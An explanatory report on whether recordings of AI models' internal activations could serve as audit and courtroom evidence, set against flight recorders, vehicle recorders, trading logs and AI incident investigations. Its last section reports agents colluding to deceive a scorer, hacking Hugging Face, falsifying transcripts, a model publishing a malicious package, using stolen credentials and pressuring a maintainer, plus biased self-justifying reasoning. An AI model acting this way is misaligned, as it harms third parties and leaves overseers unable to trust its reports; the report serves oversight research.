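# Recording the Internal States of Deployed AI Models as Audit and Legal Evidence

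## What an internal-state record is

An internal-state record is a stored copy of the numbers that an AI model computed while producing a particular output, or of scores and descriptions derived from those numbers. Investigators of AI failures usually work from the text of the system's input and output, and sometimes from the reasoning that the model wrote in between. Researchers can now use these numbers to learn some things that never appear in the text, and at least one large developer already scans the numbers for signs of misbehaviour. No known law requires anyone to keep such records. It is an open question whether they could serve as evidence, as flight recorders and transaction logs do. The question matters in practice to anyone who shares O'Keefe and Winter's worry, in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), that AI nobody can scrutinise undermines accountability.

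Suppose a man with back pain writes to a chatbot late at night that he has just taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks when he can take more. That is twice the usual daily limit for an adult, and the chatbot should tell him to call a poison centre at once. Instead, it tells him to wait six hours before the next dose. He does, his liver fails, and he sues the company that runs the chatbot. His lawyer asks whether the system's internal state, before it answered, indicated that the dose was dangerous or that the man was in distress. Nobody disputes the text of the conversation, but it cannot settle that question.

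The answer would change where people look for the fault. If the danger registered nowhere in the model, the model seems to have lacked medical competence. If it did register but the reply did not reflect it, people would look for a cause in between, such as training that rewarded soothing replies or a company instruction to keep them short. Neither finding would settle liability. To be testable, "registered" here means that the numbers inside the model differed systematically between safe and dangerous doses. It does not imply that the model knew or felt anything as a person would.

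### From tokens to activations

Software first cuts the man's message into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, from dozens to possibly over 100 depending on the model, according to the forum essay *When emotion descriptors fail*. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "tylenol" comes to reflect the 8,000 that precedes it. A second step transforms the list for each token separately. In the usual design the layer adds both results to the existing list and does not replace it:

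$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{transformation}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the list for token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the list at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

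The weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every customer, while activations belong to a single run. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines three fairly small models in which each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers, so a 25-token question produces about 3.3 million numbers before the first word of the reply.

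A model's internal states are normally discarded because delivering an answer does not require keeping them. Once a layer has passed on its result, the chip reuses the memory. Servers do cache values computed from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token, but they free the cache when the answer is complete or, with some providers, minutes or hours later. They do not file it under a customer's name. Usually only the text is kept. Taylor, summarising *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that current systems also store their memories and communicate with other systems in text, which makes these easier to review. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers instead.

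### What the numbers can show

Activations are useful as evidence only if someone can connect them to something a court cares about. Features provide that connection. They are directions or components in activations that track a concept people can name. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm". The further an activation points along one of these directions, the higher its score for that emotion.

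Sofroniew and colleagues then ran a test very close to the Tylenol case. They used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varied only the number, and read the scores at the last token before the reply. The "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose became life-threatening, according to Anthropic's lay summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The wording hardly changed, and other templates with other quantities also moved the scores, so they conclude that the directions follow the meaning of a prompt and not its surface wording.

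A stored "afraid" score from the moment before the reply would therefore be relevant to the lawyer's first question, but it would be easy to read too much into it. The same researchers found that these directions follow whichever emotion concept matters at that point in the text, and do not by themselves keep track of any one person's state. A high score would support the claim that the dose pushed the computation towards danger, but it would not establish whose fear it represented, let alone that the model had concluded that this man was overdosing.

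Answering the question about the man's distress requires a readout about the user, and researchers have built those too. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report directions in several chatbots that correspond to implicit inferences about the person typing. Holmov and colleagues covered 13 attributes, among them income, intent and perceived emotional state, which had six possible values, including neutral, stressed and excited. They recover the model's guess, which may be wrong or stereotyped. In all three of their models, the default user came out as male, European and middle-income.

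A further difficulty, which may be more awkward for a court, is that a probe's high accuracy cannot prove that the model has a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes (small classifiers trained on activations) that Chen's group had published in 2024 for reading a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A simple classifier that saw only the surface wording of the conversations, without a language model, did almost as well. It scored 0.92 against the probes' 0.94 for gender, and both scored 0.98 for age. The model may still have a picture of its user, but these scores don't establish that. In this case, a readout of "stressed" might only restate that the man typed in a stressed way, which a jury can see for itself.

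### Four kinds of record

Suppose that the company had logged the moment just before the reply in every form available to it. The entries below are invented.

| Kind of record | Entry for run 7F3A, 23:41:07 |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Input: "I just took 8,000 mg of tylenol for my back pain. When can I take more?" Output: 48 tokens, beginning "Wait at least six hours" |
| Chain of thought | "User has back pain and asks about spacing doses. Usual interval is four to six hours. Give the longer figure, keep it brief." |
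| Raw activations | Layer 21 of 32, token 25: 0.118, −1.942, 0.067, and 4,093 further numbers |
| Readouts | "Afraid" +0.14; "calm" −0.09; user state "stressed", 0.71; generated description: "question about a medicine dose that is too high" |

The transcript is the stored text of the run: prompts, outputs, any calls to outside tools, and the chain of thought if the company keeps it. Anyone can read it, and the man can check it against his own memory or screenshots. It doesn't show what happened between the question and the answer unless it includes the chain of thought.

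The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers train reasoning models to produce this text at length, and mostly reward it only indirectly, through the final answer. It can therefore contain things that a model's outputs would not, including an intent to misbehave. The chain of thought also deserves attention because of how language models are built. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, transformers, the standard design for these models, can do only a limited amount of step-by-step processing in one pass through their layers. For longer reasoning, the model has to write out results from its upper layers as text and read them again so that its lower layers can use them.

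The Tylenol reply needed no long reasoning, though. A model may recognise a dangerous dose in a single pass, and then nothing forces it to write that down. The invented entry never mentions the number 8,000. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* acknowledges that a chain of thought does not represent a model's full computation. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's answers shifted when it recognised certain AI researchers, yet its reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more capable, though it concedes that its measures are imperfect proxies.

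Raw activations are closest to what the model computed, but no human can read them. The row of numbers in the table is meaningless unless the log identifies the exact model version, run, layer and token, because a tool trained on one model's activations cannot simply be used on another's. The term "internal-state record" therefore covers stored activations and readouts only when somebody has tied them to one identified run.

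A readout is any score, label or text that a tool derives from activations to describe what they represent. Probes produce scores. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, produce lists of features. Other tools produce sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description is counted as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false, and some mention details that were not in the text the model was processing.

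If the activations are kept, an analyst can compute new readouts from them years later, with better tools. If only the readouts are kept, the analyst is limited to the questions someone chose in advance. For example, the 13 attributes listed by Holmov and colleagues include perceived emotional state but nothing like "has taken too much medicine", and no later analyst could extract that from the 13 stored labels.

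OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath an AI reviewer and an investigating agent. Taylor likewise reports that simple probes are starting to enter production use. However, a probe can score activations and raise alarms without leaving a record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, but its list omits activations.

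### Audit, investigation and proof

People who call for better records of AI systems often want them for different purposes. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. For evidence, it is useful to separate routine audit (before release or in service), accident investigation and proof in court, because a record good enough for one can be badly inadequate for another.

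An auditor wants to know how a model behaves across many runs. Anthropic used its text readouts in this way and found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test in 16% of runs of one coding evaluation, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had opted in to training. An occasional false reading has little effect on such a rate, provided that the errors do not all go in the same direction. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the readouts and does not rely on single claims. The auditor mostly needs records in a consistent format, from a fair sample of runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes similar records for ordinary events in a model's lifecycle, kept in a common ledger that covers fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring and is protected against unnoticed changes.

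An accident investigator has one run to examine and does not yet know what went wrong. The model may have misread the number, or an earlier message in the conversation may have influenced its response. Fixed readouts are poorly suited to this work because the decisive question may be one that nobody thought to ask beforehand. The investigator needs either the raw activations or everything required for a replay, which means running the same model again on the stored transcript to recompute them. Taylor recommends that developers keep logs sufficient to reproduce and investigate concerning behaviour. An investigator can tolerate doubtful readings, though, because a false lead wastes only some time and other evidence can confirm a good one.

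In court, the record has to support a claim about one particular run, and the opposing side has every reason to attack it. Suppose a probe for dangerous doses is wrong in one run out of fifty. An auditor can correct for that error rate across many runs, but a lawyer relying on the record has to answer the suggestion that the probe was wrong in this run. The opposing side will also ask who made the record and who could have altered it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging, which produces notes for engineers fixing faults, from audit in a stricter sense, which produces evidence for adjudication and so needs a fixed structure, no missing entries and protection against tampering.

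Even a tamper-proof log may come from the party with the most to lose. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares records written by an AI agent's own software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew may be careful and honest, but anyone relying on the logbook has to trust them. Trust in a flight recorder rests instead on the manufacturer, which seals it, and an independent investigator, who controls how it is opened. In the Tylenol case, the company would have built the model, trained the probe, chosen the threshold and stored the score.

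Whether an internal-state record could help that court depends on four questions. The first is whether anyone can store it, since one short question to a small model generates millions of numbers. The second is whether the court can trust it, both as a genuine copy and as a true account of what the model computed. The third is whether the company is allowed to keep it, since the same numbers may encode guesses about the man's income, mood and politics that he never offered. The fourth is whether anyone will be able to use it. The man would have to learn that the record exists, obtain it, find an expert who can interpret it and isn't paid by the company, and persuade a judge to let the jury hear what the expert found.

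## How flight recorders, vehicle recorders and transaction logs serve as evidence

Courts and accident investigators have relied on machine-made records for decades. Like recordings of a model's internal states, these records raise problems of storage, trust, privacy and access. Their authority comes from rules about what goes into the record, how accurate it must be, who holds it afterwards and how it may be used, not merely from the fact that a machine made them. Aviation has the most complete rules, but even there important recordings are regularly lost.

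### Aircraft recorders

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores conversation, radio calls and background sounds such as warnings and engine noise. For airliners built since August 2002, US regulations require the data recorder to store at least 88 quantities and specify a range, an accuracy and a recording interval for each. Heading, for example, must be recorded every second and be accurate to within 2 degrees. The operator must also document how the stored values correspond to what the sensors measured. An investigator who has never seen the aircraft can therefore tell what each number means and roughly how wrong it could be.

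The investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shows how recorded acceleration can help explain an accident. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off the Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft, so it had to explain why the panel had stayed on during earlier flights. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing engineers used vertical acceleration recorded on nine flights to estimate how much the aircraft's movements had reduced the effective weight of the 63-pound panel. The lowest estimate was about 25 pounds. The estimates had an error of about 0.15 g either way. The data came from a quick access recorder, which airlines use for their own monitoring and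 are not required to fit.

The voice recording of the flight was overwritten. The recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it ran for as long as the aircraft had power. Under Alaska Airlines' manual, pilots were supposed to pull the circuit breaker after an accident, but the crew didn't, and mechanics got there too late. The surviving audio starts about an hour and 20 minutes after the panel came off, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour. As a result, the NTSB could not determine why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk to each other over the interphone.

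A two-hour cockpit voice recorder is designed to record over its oldest audio. A catastrophic crash cuts the power and saves the last two hours, but after a milder event someone has to remember to switch the recorder off. Recordings of near misses are therefore more likely to be lost than recordings of crashes. In 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway in San Francisco, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recording was overwritten before the airline's officials learned how serious the event had been. The National Transportation Safety Board lists more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio, many of them into runway incursions.

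The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, and Europe has required them on new large aircraft since 2021. The FAA rule, which followed an act of Congress, requires them on new US aircraft at an extra cost of at most about $5,209 each. Existing airliners have until 16 May 2030 to comply, according to FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. In the meantime, FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026) offers only voluntary guidance, which advises operators to write preservation steps into their flight, maintenance and dispatch manuals (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*).

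An AI service is more like the undamaged aircraft than the wreck, because its servers keep running after a harmful answer. The harm may also take time to appear. The man who took too much Tylenol might not learn that his liver was failing until days later, and by then even a recorder with a 25-hour loop would have overwritten the relevant run.

#### Who may hear a cockpit recording

After a serious accident, the NTSB usually takes the recorder and extracts the data in its own laboratory, so the airline and the manufacturer do not control the original. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for these investigations, makes preventing accidents their sole purpose and excludes assigning blame. It also restricts the release of cockpit recordings for other uses, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

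In the US, 49 USC 1114 bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. But people have since used AI to approximate cockpit audio. When a party to a lawsuit requests the recording, 49 USC 1154 requires the judge to review it in private first. The judge may release it only if the available transcript is not enough for the party to receive a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. Even then, the judge must confine its use to that case and may admit it only under seal.

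The same section bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in civil suits for damages. The Board's regulations exempt its investigators' factual reports from this bar, so a jury may see the measurements but not the Board's opinion about the cause.

Pilots accept cockpit voice recorders partly because of limits on how the recordings can be used, though many still dislike them. Of 114 submissions on the 25-hour rule, 37 raised privacy concerns. Unions feared leaks and disciplinary action, and some commenters predicted that crews would speak less freely. The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate, but conceded that it can't control what an airline does with a recording after the recorder goes back to its owner. Proposals for AI incident reports borrow from this exchange of information for limits on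 its use, and some include safe harbours for the companies that file the reports.

### Transaction logs

Securities regulators wanted a complete record of ordinary trading. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 613, which ordered exchanges and brokers to report every order and its later changes, routing, cancellation and execution to a central database called the consolidated audit trail. Brokers must keep the clocks that timestamp these events within 50 milliseconds of official time. A separate rule, 17a-4, long required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2022, it has also allowed them to use a system that preserves every version and logs who changed what and when.

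Much of the audit trail's credibility comes from duplicate reporting. A broker that sends an order and the exchange that receives it both report the event, so a false entry by one will usually not match the other's. An AI company's record of its own model's activations has no second record to check it against.

The trail omits the trader's reasons, which can matter more than anything it records. US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so a log full of cancellations does not prove the offence. In *United States v. Coscia*, the first criminal conviction for spoofing, prosecutors had strong statistics on Michael Coscia's cancellations, but they also called the programmer who had built his trading software. He testified that Coscia had asked for large orders to act as decoys. European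 rules, unlike American ones, require firms to identify the algorithm behind an investment decision, but the identifier doesn't explain why the algorithm made it.

If a language model had placed Coscia's orders on its own initiative, no programmer could have testified about what it was designed to do with them. Much of the appeal of internal-state records is that they might provide evidence of a model's reasons, which a transaction log does not contain.

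### Event data recorders in cars

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which stores data from the few seconds around a crash. US rules govern these recorders but do not require manufacturers to install them in ordinary cars. A basic recorder must store speed, throttle position and brake status for the five seconds before impact, with speed accurate to 1 km/h. In December 2024 regulators adopted a rule extending this period to 20 seconds. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. By federal statute the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and with some exceptions anyone else needs consent or a court order to access them.

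These recorders can show, for example, that a car was travelling at 62 mph and that nobody braked. They were not designed to show why an automated driving system failed to brake, and in 2018 no standard required recorders to do so. Fortune (2018) reported that the road safety regulator had told the NTSB it was working on a standard with industry groups and would rely on voluntary guidance in the meantime. The companies therefore held the data and could choose what to publish. Days after a driver died in a Tesla Model X in March 2018, Tesla announced that his hands had been off the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash.

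### The perception log in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system logged each object its sensors detected, the class it assigned to the object, the path it predicted and the action it planned. Uber supplied a playback of this data at the NTSB's request, and investigators used it to reconstruct the sequence below.

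| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, here and below) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the lane to the left | None |
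| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Emergency: suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

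Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it assigned no expected direction of travel to an object classed as "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also chosen the one-second suppression deliberately, because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently and unnecessarily.

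Without the log, the video could easily have misled people. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. The radar had detected her 3.6 seconds earlier. (Investigators who visited the site at the same hour also found it considerably brighter than it looks on the video.)

The log was informative because the software used the values it recorded. Engineers had defined the label "other" and written the code that gave objects with that label no direction of travel. The "other" logged at 5.2 seconds reflects what the system computed, because the program used that label in its next step. A readout from a language model lacks this guarantee, because the model may not have used anything like a probe's "dangerous dose" score to compose its reply.

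Even so, the log did not record how the classifier reached its output. The NTSB's table does not show why the lidar data produced "vehicle" at one moment and "bicycle" at another. Answering that kind of question would require records of a neural network's internal states.

Investigators also had no independent copy of the most important entries, the classifications. The Volvo's own modules had saved 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the NTSB checked that their data on the vehicle's motion agreed with Uber's. But Uber had switched off Volvo's driver-assistance system during the test, so that system's module had no record of what it would have detected.

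The log did not settle who was to blame. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks, so no jury weighed the log in a suit by them. If they had sued, their lawyers could not have used the table above as evidence, because NTSB reports are barred in damages cases, and would have had to obtain the underlying data another way.

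### The recovered data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury did decide the second case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the Tahoe.

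Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot should not have worked on such a road. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that they also argued that data and video showed the system had detected the Tahoe and failed to warn the driver. They needed the car's electronic record of the crash to support that claim, but Tesla told them it did not have the key data.

The plaintiffs took a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer to greentheonly, a hacker who recovers data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes, he found the data Tesla had said it didn't have, marked for deletion, according to Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). He also found confirmation that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" moments after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* adds that Tesla later told the court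 it had the data. After the trial, Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla on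 9 July and lists the case as pending.

It is hard to say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict, since the jurors also heard about the design and marketing of Autopilot. The plaintiffs got the data because a second copy was in the wrecked car, outside Tesla's control. How they got it matters more for AI records than its effect on the verdict, because a chatbot's activations exist only on the company's servers. If the man in the Tylenol case gave a hacker his phone, the hacker would find only the conversation the man already has.

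### How internal-state records compare

People trust these records mostly because of four properties. "Limited use" here means special legal limits on who may use the record and for what.

| Record | Fixed meaning | Known error | Independent custody | Limited use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Yes, by regulation | Yes, for each quantity | Yes, after a serious accident | Few limits |
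| Cockpit voice recorder | Mostly: speech and familiar sounds | No single figure | Yes, after a serious accident | Yes, by statute |
| Market audit trail | Yes, by regulation | Yes, for timestamps | Yes, in a central database | Yes, for regulators' purposes |
| Car event data recorder | Yes, by regulation | Yes, for each quantity | Partly: in the car, and the owner's property | Yes, with exceptions |
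| Uber's perception log | Yes, in Uber's own code | Not for the classifications | No | Only for the NTSB's report |
| Tesla's crash data | Partly: a specialist had to decode it | Not public | Only through the copy in the car | Ordinary court rules |
| Internal-state record today | No for activations; for readouts, it depends on the tool | Sometimes, on test data | No | No special limits |

An internal-state record today has at best part of one of these properties. A developer can measure how often a probe errs on labelled examples, but real conversations may differ from those examples enough to change the error rate. A legislature could set custody rules and limits on use for AI records, much as Congress did for cockpit recordings, but it could not give the records a fixed meaning. The label "other" had a definite meaning in Tempe because Uber's engineers had written it into the program,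 whereas a language model develops its internal representations in training, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they stand for.

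## What investigators of AI incidents have had to work with

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The outside investigators who reconstructed the attack worked mainly from the messages the agents had exchanged and the transcripts of their runs. Anthropic, which was investigating incidents of its own that summer, also re-ran the models and read their activations. The re-runs were a major reason the company changed its conclusions, but the activations added only weak support.

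### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many used the messages to look for ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

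METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their two main sources were both text. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

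In their chain of thought, the agents wrote openly about cheating and recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined it anyway because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Investigators of human wrongdoing rarely get such a candid account of motive written at the time.

Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, though, and an unknown share broke off early. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The changes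 METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could redact anything that was not public. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming, and it stands by its own findings. But it acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Air crash investigators, who take the flight recorder back to a government laboratory, don't have to worry about whether they will be invited again.

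Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one summary of a malicious code submission did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. An opposing lawyer would use these weaknesses to challenge the analysis. Activations would have given the investigators even more to analyze.

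The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could not stop a run halfway and ask the agent what it was doing, change what the agent had seen to test whether it would act differently, or replay a transcript to recompute the model's activations.

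As a result, at least one question remained open, which was why the agents took great care over how the scorer would judge their recorded actions yet seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this through training or picked it up from reading about such scorers, but it does not know.

### A transcript that misled its readers

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their chain of thought.

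In September Anthropic revised that judgment, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Its main concern was Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

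Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in any of the incidents, so tampering cannot explain why the first reading was mistaken. The company ran experiments to test whether the reasoning in the transcript was credible, and these required the model as well as the text.

| What Anthropic did | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time | The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its actions |
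| Paused the run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems | About 88% of answers acknowledged this soon after the model chose its plan, but only about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 |
| Told the model that its operators would not read the answer | Acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
| Re-ran the moment when it chose its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs instead of 11%, but went ahead just as often, about 45% of the time |
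| Inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route |

The fourth result is the strongest evidence against the model's stated reasoning. If the belief that everything was simulated had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have made it hold back more often. But the last result shows that realism mattered to some extent, because a flat statement about it stopped the model. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

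### What the activations added

Anthropic then looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not put into words. It used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, and the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means that the model was in a state typical of text just before "perhaps", whether or not the model went on to write the word.

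Words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where the model called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in a matched comparison. Of 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had an NLA description indicating that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA description referred to a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

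It is hard to know how much weight to give the 19% figure. NLAs sometimes invent details, and because an NLA is built from a language model, it might produce the word "real" only because Stripe pages are usually real. It would be most useful to compare this figure with how often the same tool produces "real" in exercises that are actually simulated.

The company also applied NLAs to the model's answers when questioned. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". A signal counted only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five repeated readings. This protects against content the tool makes up in a single reading, but not against a consistent misreading. Anthropic points out that the phrase may only describe the text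 itself, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

In another incident, involving an unreleased research model, Anthropic had a comparison group. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers the model said it would not but carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed the rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is weak confirmation because the numbers are small. The model said it would not continue and then stopped in only 15 other answers. If those were the comparison group, one would expect less than one signal among them even if the signal were equally common in both groups.

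The activations also provided some evidence in this model's favour. They showed no sign that it was leaving doubts about the simulation out of its reasoning during the run, except at one point in the transcript where it seemed to be constructing reasons to continue.

Anthropic describes the findings on Mythos 5 as inconclusive on their own. It gives them some weight because the results from the two tools were consistent with each other and with the model's shifting answers to questions. In general, it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Relying on this corroboration is reasonable for an internal investigation, but the same company built the model, chose the tools and interpreted the results. It has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

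Another test of Mythos 5 shows what an investigator can establish without activations. In July 2026, some of the models UK AISI was running on a cybersecurity challenge began acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

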